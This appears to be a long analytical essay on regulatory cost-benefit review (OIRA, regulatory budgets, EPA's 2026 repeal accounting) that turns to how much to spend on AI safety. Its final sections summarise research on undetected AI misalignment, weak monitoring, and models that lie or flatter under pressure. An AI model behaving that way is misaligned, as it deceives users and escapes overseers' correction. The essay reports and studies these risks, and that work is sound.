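A regulator can't tell whether a plant meets a fixed risk level without estimating the probability of harm. A cost-benefit test also requires that probability, along with the cost and the number of people at risk, but the regulator can use the test to calculate how much a safeguard must reduce the probability to justify its cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and might prevent an accident that would kill 1,000 people. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.2 million, it is worth buying if it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by at least 1 in 7,100. A regulator who can't estimate the reduction may still be able to judge whether it is likely to be that large.

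With a gross disproportion multiple of ten, the required reduction falls to 1 in 71,000. The British test also requires the company to show why it should not do more, so a lack of evidence tends to favour the safeguard. Inspectors can avoid the calculation by relying on good practice, but ONR admits that this is less helpful for novel hazards, whose probability is often unknown.

ALARA can work without a reliable estimate of risk if regulators can measure exposure. An engineer can compare two ways of shielding a reactor by dose and cost even if scientists disagree about how harmful the dose is. But to decide when to stop reducing the dose, the engineer needs a value for avoiding each unit of it, and that value depends on the disputed risk.

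The best available technology test requires the least knowledge of the hazard. The regulator needs to know what equipment exists, how well it works and whether companies can afford it. It can therefore apply the test when the probability of harm is unknown, but the test doesn't show when the best equipment costs far more than it is worth or leaves a plant too dangerous.

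## Can central review and regulatory budgets correct the pattern?

An agency applies these tests to its own hazard and has no reason to ask how the money could be used elsewhere. Since the 1970s, American presidents have tried to correct this by having White House officials review agencies' rules. Several governments have also capped the total cost that rules may impose. This review has probably helped stop a few of the most expensive rules, but it has rarely moved effort from one hazard to another. Most caps have a worse flaw, because they limit the cost of rules without accounting for the benefits.

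### How OIRA review works

Formal White House oversight of rules began under President Ford. President Carter then required agencies to choose cost-effective rules, but Viscusi explains that this screened out little because a bad rule is usually the cheapest way to achieve its full benefits, even though it costs far more than those benefits are worth. For example, a rule that removes the last trace of a pollutant at $1 billion per life saved passes a cost-effectiveness test if nothing cheaper removes it.

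Under President Reagan's stricter Executive Order 12291 (1981), an agency could issue a rule only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs, and it had to write a full analysis of any rule with a yearly effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office that Congress had just created within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), became the reviewer.

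President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 (1993) still governs the process. It softened the test by requiring that benefits "justify" costs rather than outweigh them, and it directed agencies to consider benefits that can't be measured in dollars. It also limited review to significant rules, which cut OIRA's workload from more than 2,000 rules a year to several hundred.

An agency sends OIRA its draft and analysis before it proposes a rule, and again before it makes the rule final. OIRA's staff pass the draft to other departments and meet outsiders who want to discuss it. They normally have 90 days to clear the rule, negotiate changes or return it with a letter of explanation. If OIRA and the agency can't agree, the president or vice-president can decide. Under OMB's 2003 guidance, agencies should also analyse a stricter and a laxer version of each major rule and report the extra costs and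 benefits of each step, which is the comparison that matters most for tunnel vision.

But an executive order can't override a law, so both orders apply their tests only as far as the law allows. When OSHA limits a toxic substance or EPA sets an air quality standard, OIRA can review the analysis but can't require the agency to act on it. In 1995 the House passed a bill that would have made a cost-benefit test override conflicting laws. Viscusi thought reform without such a provision would be largely symbolic, but the House and Senate never agreed on a bill.

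Review also misses a lot of regulation. It covers new rules but not the thousands already in force. Most Superfund cleanups aren't reviewed because EPA chooses them site by site under general guidelines, although Viscusi puts their median cost at $3.6 billion per cancer prevented. For decades review also left out independent agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. Robert Hahn and Erin Layburn complained in the magazine Regulation (2003) that these agencies got "a virtual free ride" on economic analysis. President Trump brought most of their rules under OIRA review in February 2025.

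### Breyer's expert body

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, Breyer proposed a more powerful body, a small group of career officials with authority across all the agencies that regulate health and environmental risks. Its members would have experience in those agencies, in Congress and at OMB, so they would understand both the science and the politics. They would compare hazards, make agencies' methods consistent, and move resources from programmes that achieved little to others that could save more lives. One of his models was the Conseil d'État, the elite body that advises the French government and reviews its decisions.

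The proposal responds to all three faults Breyer described. OIRA reviews a rule after an agency sends it, so it can question the last increment of a cleanup but has little influence over which hazard the agency picks. Breyer's group would have set priorities before anyone drafted a rule. He also wanted to insulate the group from politics, and hoped that a record of good decisions would gradually rebuild the public trust that the vicious circle had destroyed.

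Congress never created the group. It could have moved only public money and staff, while companies and their customers bear most of the cost of regulation. It would also have required Congress to give up some control over budgets and rewrite the laws that forbid agencies to weigh costs.

Flatt's objection about values is harder to answer, because moving money from waste sites to vaccination would mean telling families beside a dump that their claim to a clean field matters less. The review body would be easiest to defend if it published its comparisons and let elected politicians decide on the largest transfers.

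### Has review made rules better?

Morrall, who worked at OIRA, compared the final rules in his table issued before Reagan's order with those issued after it. Some critics suspected that the programme was meant to give business "relief" whatever the effect on the public. Morrall concluded that it had brought "reform", because the mean cost per life saved had fallen, costs varied less between rules, and the rules seemed no less strict.

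The evidence is thin. The first two columns of figures below are Morrall's, in 1984 dollars. The third adds the eight proposals from his table that later became final rules, using the costs from Viscusi's 1996 list.

| | Before 1981 | 1981 to 1986 | 1981 onwards, with eight later rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rules | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| Mean cost per life saved | $30.4 million | $17 million | $3.3 billion |
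| Median cost per life saved | $1.3 million | $2.8 million | $5.3 million |

Most of the improvement in the mean comes from one rule, the 1979 ban on DES in cattle feed, which cost $132 million per life saved. Without it, the earlier mean falls to about $20 million. The later mean depends just as heavily on one rule, since the formaldehyde limit accounts for nearly all of the $3.3 billion. The medians are more reliable, and they rose. Agencies may have used up the cheapest opportunities before 1981, so the rise doesn't show that review made rules worse. But it gives no support to the idea that OIRA held down the cost of a typical rule.

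Viscusi found that OMB had never rejected a rule costing less than $142 million per life saved, about 28 times the $5 million he took as a reasonable limit. In his lists, every rule below $142 million either went ahead or was still pending. Of the ten rules at or above that cost, eight failed, and the two that became final included the most expensive of all.

Discounting makes this record look worse than it was. The $142 million rule would have limited arsenic from glass factories. If the cancers took 20 years to appear, removing Morrall's 10 percent discount rate lowers its cost to about $21 million per life, or four times Viscusi's limit. The lists may also miss some of OIRA's influence, because an agency that expects an objection can soften or drop a draft before publishing it. But OMB was not responsible for every rejection in the lists, and Heinzerling credited many of them to the agencies.

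A comparison between agencies suggests that review matters less than an agency's own habits and laws. All the Department of Transportation's rules in Viscusi's lists pass his test. The department was already using a value of a statistical life of just under $3 million, and refused to issue rules that cost more per life saved. Many EPA and OSHA rules fail the test, even though both agencies went through the same White House review.

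In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the wider research and found that governments' analyses often fell well short of basic standards. They saw little evidence that the analyses had substantially improved decisions. The lack of evidence is partly a measurement problem, since nobody can observe the rules that agencies would have written without review. Small improvements can also justify the cost of analysis. A $1 million study pays for itself if it cuts 1 percent from the yearly cost of a $100 million rule without reducing the benefits.

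Agencies often gave OIRA little evidence on which to judge a rule. Hahn and Layburn looked at the 34 new rules in OMB's 2002 report that did more than transfer money. Agencies had put dollar values on at least some costs and some benefits for only 12 of them. Nine rules clearly passed a cost-benefit test, two clearly failed, and the results for the other 23 were uncertain. Hahn and Layburn thought OMB would never grade agencies' work openly, because criticising another part of the same administration would be too politically damaging.

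### Does review weaken protection?

Opponents of OIRA argue that it mostly helps industry by delaying and weakening rules. In February 2011, for example, OSHA sent OIRA a proposed limit on silica dust, which scars the lungs and causes cancer in people who cut stone and concrete. OIRA kept it for two and a half years. OSHA expected the limit to save nearly 700 lives a year, so if the review delayed the whole programme by two years, about 1,400 people will eventually die whom the limit would have saved.

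That case was extreme but not unique. Curtis Copeland, who studied the delays for the Administrative Conference of the United States in 2013, found that reviews averaged about 50 days from 1994 to 2011, then 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Officials told him that the White House had held back some rules to avoid controversy before the 2012 election, a reason unrelated to the rules' costs and benefits.

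The evidence that OIRA favours industry is less clear. The Center for Progressive Reform, a group of academics who support stronger regulation, found in 2011 that about 65 percent of the people at OIRA's meetings with outsiders represented industry, five times as many as represented public interest groups. Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, replied that the office met anyone who asked, and that most of the comments it sent to agencies came from other departments. If so, the attendance figures reflect who asked for meetings and don't establish that OIRA favoured industry.

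A 2004 paper by Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey tried to test the charge against three past decisions that they thought everyone now approved of. They argued that cost-benefit analysis would have led to the wrong decision in each case. Carlin, an EPA economist, went through the cases in reply.

One case was the decision in the 1960s not to build dams in the Grand Canyon. Carlin had helped write a cost-benefit analysis that found the dams uneconomic. His critics based their argument on the higher price of nuclear power, the main alternative, in the following decade. This is a weak objection, because the analysis used the prices builders were offering at the time.

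Vinyl chloride is a better case for the critics. In 1974 OSHA had a cost forecast about four times too high and little evidence on how many cancers the gas caused, and Carlin accepts that an analysis might well have come out against the limit. He replies that regulators should still know when they are taking a leap of faith, and may take it anyway where the law permits. This is reasonable if the analysis is only advice, but less reassuring if OIRA can use it to send a rule back, because the benefits of controlling a new hazard are often the last thing to be measured.

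The critics argued that EPA lacked the data for a cost-benefit analysis in 1973, when it first decided to reduce lead in petrol. Carlin thought an analysis with modern data would almost certainly have favoured that decision, and EPA's own analysis in 1985 supported removing most of the remaining lead. On residual risk more generally, he concluded that a regulator can take the cheap steps early and postpone the most expensive ones until the evidence improves, and that economic analysis is most useful for deciding where to stop.

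Review can also produce new protection. In September 2001 OIRA, by then under Graham, began sending "prompt letters" urging agencies to act where the benefits seemed to exceed the costs. In one, it asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to finish a rule requiring food labels to show trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. The FDA did so in 2003, expecting the labels to prevent 250 to 500 deaths a year for a one-time cost of $140 million to $250 million. Even counting only the first full year's benefits, that is at most about $1 million per life saved. The FDA had proposed the rule in 1999, so OIRA can take credit only for speeding it up.

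Another prompt letter asked OSHA to consider promoting defibrillators in workplaces. OSHA published advice to employers but never required the devices. Prompt letters have no legal force, and an agency with a full agenda can ignore them. In the same period, OIRA was returning draft rules at the highest rate since 1984, according to Hahn and Layburn. It thus had much more power to block rules than to initiate them.

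### A budget for regulation

In 1980 DeMuth proposed a different remedy, a regulatory budget. An agency has a limited budget for its own staff, but companies pay to comply with its rules, so it has little reason to keep compliance costs down. Under a regulatory budget, Congress and the president would limit the total compliance costs that each agency could impose in a year. The agency would choose how to use its allowance, without White House economists arguing over every rule.

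A regulatory budget could counter tunnel vision by limiting the compliance costs an agency can impose. If EPA uses its budget to remove the last traces of one chemical, it has less for others, so it has a reason to shift money until the last dollar saves about the same number of lives everywhere. But setting the limit requires a view of the benefits. The costs are also only forecasts, since firms pay them rather than the Treasury, and an agency near its limit would be tempted to forecast low.

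In practice, most governments have required agencies to offset the cost of new rules by removing old ones. The invented figures below show how this can go wrong. Each life saved is again valued at $14.2 million.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Lives saved per year | Yearly benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (existing) | $100 million | 60 | $852 million | $752 million |
| B (existing) | $40 million | 2 | $28 million | −$12 million |
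| C (existing) | $30 million | 1 | $14 million | −$16 million |
| D (new) | $100 million | 20 | $284 million | $184 million |

The best plan is to issue rule D, keep A, and repeal B and C, but a cap that allows no increase in total costs forbids it because it raises them by $30 million. The agency can repeal B and C and give up D, which would have saved 20 lives a year. If a court or a new law requires D, the agency has to repeal A to stay under the cap, and 40 more people die each year than if it had changed nothing.

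If B and C had cost $100 million between them, the same cap would have worked well, because the agency could have offset D's cost by removing two rules that weren't worth keeping. An offset rule is therefore a reasonable bet where many existing rules are expensive and do little, but a poor one where most are good. Nobody can tell from the cap itself which is the case.

### Britain, Canada and the United States

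Britain introduced a "one in, one out" rule in 2011. It became "one in, two out" in 2013 and "one in, three out" in 2016. The rule counted only net costs to business. In 2016 the National Audit Office, which checks public spending for Parliament, found that the government's savings target left out some of the largest new burdens, including a much higher minimum wage. It also found that departments did little to check whether the forecast savings had occurred. Parliament abolished the target in 2023.

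The policy may also have done serious harm. In 2017 a fire spread up the combustible cladding of Grenfell Tower in London and killed 72 people. The public inquiry reported in 2024 that the deregulatory agenda had so dominated the housing department that matters affecting safety were "ignored, delayed or disregarded". Eric Pickles, the minister in charge until 2015, testified that the policy did not apply to building regulations, but the inquiry found that documents from the time contradicted him. The inquiry also blamed dishonest manufacturers and years of official neglect, so nobody can say how many of the deaths a different policy would have prevented.

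Canada's federal "one-for-one" rule, in force since 2012, is more modest. It requires regulators to offset only paperwork costs, not the cost of protective equipment or safer processes, so it poses little danger to a good safety rule. The government puts the savings at only tens of millions of dollars a year.

In 2001, British Columbia set out to remove a third of its individual regulatory requirements in three years, and it beat the target. Bentley Coffey and Patrick McLaughlin, economists associated with the free-market Mercatus Center, estimated that this raised the province's yearly economic growth by about one percentage point. That would be a huge effect, but the same government also cut income tax by a quarter, and the effects of the two are hard to separate with data from only one province. Counting requirements also doesn't measure any change in safety.

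President Trump's 2017 order required agencies to identify two rules to remove for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. *Regulatory Review in Anti-Regulatory Times* (Farber 2018) describes such devices as an extra layer on top of the existing review system. By the end of 2020 OMB had claimed savings of nearly $200 billion, much of them from looser fuel economy standards for cars. But drivers would spend most of the savings from the looser standards on extra fuel, and the agencies' own analysis put the standards' net effect between a loss of about $13 billion and a gain of about $16 billion, depending on the discount rate.

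President Biden revoked the order in 2021. In January 2025 Trump issued a stricter one, which requires agencies to identify ten rules to remove for each new rule and counts guidance documents as rules. It also required agencies to bring the total cost of their new rules well below zero that year. The ratio alone means little, since an agency can satisfy it by removing ten obsolete documents. The cost limit has more effect, and it gives agencies a strong reason to announce the largest savings they can.

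### EPA's accounts in 2026

In January 2026, EPA decided to stop putting a dollar value on the health gains from reducing soot (fine particles) and ozone. The decision appeared in the analysis of a rule on gas turbines, but it covers every proposal from EPA's air office, including the repeal of greenhouse gas limits on power stations, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

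EPA argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, because it had often published single figures without a range and because the effects of the remaining pollution had become harder to estimate as the air became cleaner. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes this reasoning and disputes it. EPA will still estimate the tons of pollution involved, and The Republic reports that the agency plans to resume putting a dollar value on the health effects once it trusts its models.

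The argument about cleaner air bears directly on residual risk, and scientists do know less about small doses than about large ones. But EPA could still publish a range of estimated deaths, as it did for arsenic, or calculate how many deaths would make a change do more harm than good. A looser rule that saves companies $100 million a year, for example, does net harm if it causes more than seven extra deaths a year. An official who doubts the exact number may still be confident that it is above or below seven.

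EPA still publishes forecasts of compliance costs, although those are often wrong too. Counting costs in full while refusing to count benefits may be unlawful, according to an article on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. Jeff Holmstead of the law firm Bracewell, who ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush, disagrees. He told NPR that EPA must consider both costs and benefits but that the courts have never said how (Bracewell, 2026).

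A month later EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks and announced savings of more than $1.3 trillion. Here are the main estimates of the repeal's effect.

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EPA's headline | Avoided costs of vehicle technology and chargers | $1.3 trillion saved |
| EPA, one of its scenarios | The same, less all the extra fuel and maintenance | $180 billion lost |
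| EPA, net estimate reported by the Associated Press | The effect after some offsetting costs | $600–790 billion saved |
| Resources for the Future | Cars only, with damage to the climate | $710 billion lost |
| Wharton | EPA's net estimate with its assumptions and accounting corrected | $670 billion lost |

The headline figure is a gross saving. FactCheck.org explains in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'* that it leaves out the fuel and maintenance that drivers will have to pay for. When EPA used the government's central forecast of fuel prices and counted all the fuel, costs came to nearly $1.5 trillion, more than the savings. EPA replied that it had published eight projections and "didn't single out scenarios to suit a narrative". That fairly describes the analysis but not the announcements, which gave only the gross figure.

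The gap between the $180 billion loss and the $790 billion gain comes from how EPA counted fuel savings. Suppose a more efficient engine adds $800 to the price of a car and saves $100 of fuel a year for 15 years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the savings are worth about $1,190, so the buyer gains $390. In half of its scenarios, EPA counted only the first two and a half years of savings, worth about $240, which turns the gain into a loss of $560.

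EPA left out later fuel savings because some research suggests that buyers will pay for only about two and a half years of them. That is right if buyers hold back because efficient cars have drawbacks that cancel out the remaining savings, but if buyers are simply short-sighted, they still save the money. The economists FactCheck.org interviewed say the evidence does not support assuming that drawbacks are the whole explanation, and that EPA counted some drawbacks twice because it had already included the cost of keeping cars as powerful as before. The Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis* points out that the research EPA relied on found that stricter standards were worth $83 billion to the public.

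Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) uses a model of what people buy to estimate the drawbacks directly, at $114 billion rather than the $665 billion that EPA's method implies. In this model, car buyers gain $717 billion from the repeal, mostly through lower prices, but higher fuel spending leaves them $170 billion worse off overall. Manufacturers gain $864 billion in profit. Families therefore lose from the repeal even if climate change does no damage, which contradicts EPA's main selling point.

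Whether the repeal benefits society as a whole, though, depends on the size of the climate damage. The manufacturers' gain minus the buyers' loss is about $694 billion, which is within the range of EPA's own net estimate. Subtracting the $1.4 trillion of climate damage turns that gain into a loss, but if the true damage were less than half as large, the repeal would still produce a net gain by this calculation. EPA left climate damage out because the repeal would change global temperature by less than the uncertainty in the estimates. But small effects can add up, just as small reductions in many people's risk of death add up to one statistical life saved.

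The model also leaves out soot and ozone. In a later article in the same series, Resources for the Future estimates the health damage from repealing both the car and power station standards at about $780 billion. Only part of this should be added to the loss from the car repeal, because some of the damage comes from power stations.

Other economists reached a similar result by correcting EPA's analysis. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026), which features the economist Arthur van Benthem, reports that the corrections turn EPA's projected gain of $600 billion to $790 billion into a loss of $670 billion, a swing of about $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Economists writing in the journal Science in August had found errors in how EPA treated fuel savings, technology prices and mileage, according to St. John's *Trump administration relied on flawed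 logic to justify scrapping vehicle emission rules* (2026). *Correcting the Logic Behind the 2026 US Vehicle Emissions Standard Rollback* attributes the contradictory official verdicts on car standards under successive presidents to selective assumptions rather than new evidence.

EPA has continued to announce savings in the same way. In September it repealed key parts of the greenhouse gas standards for power stations and claimed savings of roughly $310 billion, according to *EPA Emissions Repeal* (Jones 2026). In *Phantom Deregulatory Savings*, Farber (2026) calls EPA's claims a "house of cards".

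White House review did not correct any of this. OMB instructs agencies to include all important costs and benefits, and OIRA exists partly to enforce that guidance. But OMB's director, Russell Vought, repeated the $1.3 trillion figure when the president announced the repeal. A reviewer who works for the president can restrain an agency that wants more regulation than the president does, but is much less likely to restrain one that is doing what the president wants.

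Breyer's insulated experts might have resisted the repeal if politicians had left them alone. Hahn and Layburn more modestly proposed an office outside the executive branch, perhaps in Congress, that would publish its own estimates for important rules. It could not have stopped the repeal, but it could have published an official net estimate on the same day as the $1.3 trillion figure. Congress authorised a trial at GAO in 2000 but never funded it.

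## How much is spent on AI safety, and how much would be justified?

There is no agreed figure for current spending on AI safety because people count different things, whereas White House reviewers receive a forecast of what a rule will cost. How much spending would be justified is even harder to estimate because it depends on how much the work reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

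### What counts as safety

Much of the cost of AI research is computing power, or compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a leading AI company that gives 50 percent of its compute to making models more capable, 45 percent to customers and an assumed 5 percent to safety research. Gan also cites one company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went on something other than paying customers. Safety research is part of that 73 percent.

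Even a small share of an AI company's compute spending would be a lot of money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the compute commitments of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. If 5 percent of that went to safety, Anthropic alone would spend $40 billion on it over the life of the contracts. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), says the United States should spend $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year on AI safety. "OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so the title implies that actual spending is below $1.5 billion a year. That is too little to include company compute on anything like the scale Gan assumes.

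Pledges and proposals are just as easy to misread. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years, which means getting AI systems far more capable than people to do what their developers intend. If a company's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would grow 256-fold in four years, and 20 percent of the original amount would be less than 0.1 percent of the final amount. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but that third would also cover ethical use.

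Estimates of research spending leave out some of the money that goes to AI safety. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports on election spending by safety groups. Companies also lose revenue when they refuse a customer or delay a release for safety reasons, and these losses don't appear in a safety budget. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), when critics attacked Anthropic's record, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of commercially costly measures that included strict filters on biology questions and support for state AI laws.

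Counting researchers or papers avoids having to work out spending, but it still requires deciding what counts as safety work. For example, an engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that the research group Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, but found no figures for how much money reached independent researchers.

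The size of the budget also depends on the fortunes of the industry it is meant to make safer. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, names AI company employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the main funders, and suspects that other large donors have much of their wealth in AI too. If AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, safety funding could fall sharply whether or not the risk did. (One person who commented on Chen's draft thought the money might also be worth much less in that world, because progress would have slowed.)

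### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones gives the most cited estimate of what would be justified in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from advanced AI at least that high. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head.

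In the model, society faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of T years, and can spend a share of its income until then on reducing it. The risk that remains is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α measures how well the money works. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, as with the successive filters on a factory. Society should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in lower risk as it would be in consumption.

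Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, and a ten-year period. He sets α by assuming that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, reducing the total from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. The baseline also assumes that people count only their own lives and that a life is worth 180 times a year's consumption. Some of the results follow.

| Case | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
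|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 0.67 percent |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent | 0.39 percent |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent | 1.20 percent |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 percent | 0.93 percent |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 percent | 0.93 percent |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 percent | 0.78 percent |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 percent | 0.56 percent |

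Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and nothing in 33 percent, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. A government that doesn't know which values are right should choose the amount with the best expected result, which may differ from this average.

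### A problem with the units

The baseline answer fails a simple cost-benefit check, because it would cost about four times as much per life saved as Jones says a life is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per American, using his figure for annual GDP per person of $85,000. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which works out to about $40 million per life saved.

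The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years' consumption, which overstates the benefit tenfold relative to the cost. With both in the same units and everything else unchanged, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4 percent. The 15.8 percent figure then corresponds to an initial risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent figure to a risk of 5 percent.

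This weakens the claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies enormous spending, but it doesn't much weaken the case for people who accept the experts' own estimates. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answers were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. At those risks, spending the large shares of GDP he calculates would still be justified after the correction, provided the spending reduces risk as effectively as he assumes.

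That last assumption is the weakest, because he had no data on what safety spending achieves. Nobody has spent 1% of a year's GDP on AI safety, let alone all of it. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, enough to employ nearly a million researchers full time at $150 an hour. Fewer than a million people know how to do this work, so much of the money would go to computing or to people with little to contribute. But the first billion dollars may achieve far more than the model implies. In its baseline, the cost per life saved is about $25 million from the first dollar, with no allowance for cheap, obvious measures that people have neglected.

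*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even at a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it, and calls present underinvestment "colossal". But the paper compares a risky future with one in which the payment guarantees a good outcome. Its estimate is therefore the value of complete safety, not the value of another dollar of research, which might reduce the risk only slightly.

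### The break-even sum

A simpler calculation makes the dependence on effectiveness plain. If a catastrophe would kill everyone in a country, a safety programme is worth its cost when

population × VSL × reduction in the chance of catastrophe > cost.

Multiplying about 340 million Americans by the Department of Transportation's VSL of $14.2 million gives $4,828 trillion, so lowering the chance by one in a million is worth about $4.8 billion. A programme costing $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance by one in 480,000, and one costing $290 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance by one in 17,000. Counting the other eight billion people in the world at any positive value would make the required reductions even smaller.

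If the risk is 1 percent, the $10 billion programme has to remove only one five-thousandth of it. But nobody can observe a change that small, and reasonable people can disagree about its size by several orders of magnitude.

| What $10 billion takes off the chance of catastrophe | Expected American lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 | $290,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 340 | $29 million |
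| 1 in 100 million | 3.4 | $2.9 billion |

AI safety spending is more cost-effective than the car safety rules in OMB's list at the top of the table, and about as poor a use of money as the extra cleanup at Kingston at the bottom. A regulator can count crashes before and after a rule on car seats and correct a bad forecast, but an AI company that goes another year without causing a catastrophe learns little about whether the chance was one in a thousand or one in a million.

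Published models differ just as widely. In Jones's baseline, spending a year's entire GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In Gan's model, customers of one AI company give up services equal to about two months' normal supply, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25 percent to 14 percent, or from 75 percent to 51 percent in a more pessimistic version. Gan says these numbers describe a scenario built from judgements about risk. Jones's numbers do too, and the two results differ mostly because the models make different assumptions.

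### The case against spending more

Some experts think the danger is very small. Growiec and Prettner take the computer scientist Yann LeCun as the low end of expert opinion. A sceptic can add that surveys measure what researchers believe, and that researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often they happen. Spending tens of billions of dollars based on a survey would fail the significant-risk test that the Supreme Court set for OSHA in the benzene case.

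*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that economic models like Jones's assume that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without examining its incentives to harm or help them. If such a system often did better by trading with people than by fighting them, the chance of catastrophe would be lower than the chance of building a misaligned system.

A third difficulty is that the break-even calculation can justify almost anything. Because the stakes are so large, a programme needs only a tiny effect to pass, and its supporters can always claim one that nobody can disprove. The same reasoning would support spending on any other danger to the whole population, however far-fetched. Some other programmes have benefits that researchers have measured. If one of them saves a life for every $5 million, a billion dollars spent on it saves about 200 people,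 and a government that diverts the money to AI safety gives up those lives for a benefit it can only guess at.

All this is a good reason to distrust precise figures and very large budgets, but a weaker reason to reject modest ones. Someone who rejects a $10 billion programme as too expensive is also relying on a guess, namely that it would lower the chance of catastrophe by less than about two in a million. They could believe this because they think AI is harmless or because they think most safety research is ineffective. The second is probably the better argument, because even a 1 percent risk is far larger than the reduction needed to justify the programme.

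Companies may also spend too little on safety if left alone, because a company pays for all of its safety research, but nearly all of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Industry insiders told Mills (2026), for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that with $7 trillion at stake, the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research.

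### Low risk, but for what reason?

On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent most kinds of catastrophic harm. But if a model did have undetected pervasive misalignment, Anthropic thought the company's precautions were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

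Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also seemed weaker to them than the published evidence implied, based on examples withheld from the public version.

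METR's review is limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their reason for thinking the risk is low matters a great deal to whether Breyer's complaint about tunnel vision applies. That complaint concerns risks that earlier spending has already made small. If the risk from AI is low because the models can't yet do much damage, it will rise as they improve, even if nobody relaxes any precautions. Such a risk isn't left over from earlier safety spending, so its small size isn't evidence of diminishing returns.

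Waiting to spend the money until models are dangerous would make sense if safety research were quick, but if it takes years, most of it has to be done beforehand. Spending early is also better in Gan's model, because knowledge gained early protects against every later danger. There may also be little warning. METR drew on much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again found the catastrophic risk low, but thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

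### Does the money go to what is easily measured?

Researchers can measure some safety problems, such as how often a model lies under pressure, flatters users or obeys a disguised harmful request, and then test whether a change in training helps. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten such problems. Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, training for about half an hour on one chip per attempt. Each team aimed to improve the model's results on three to five tests at once without making it worse at general tasks.

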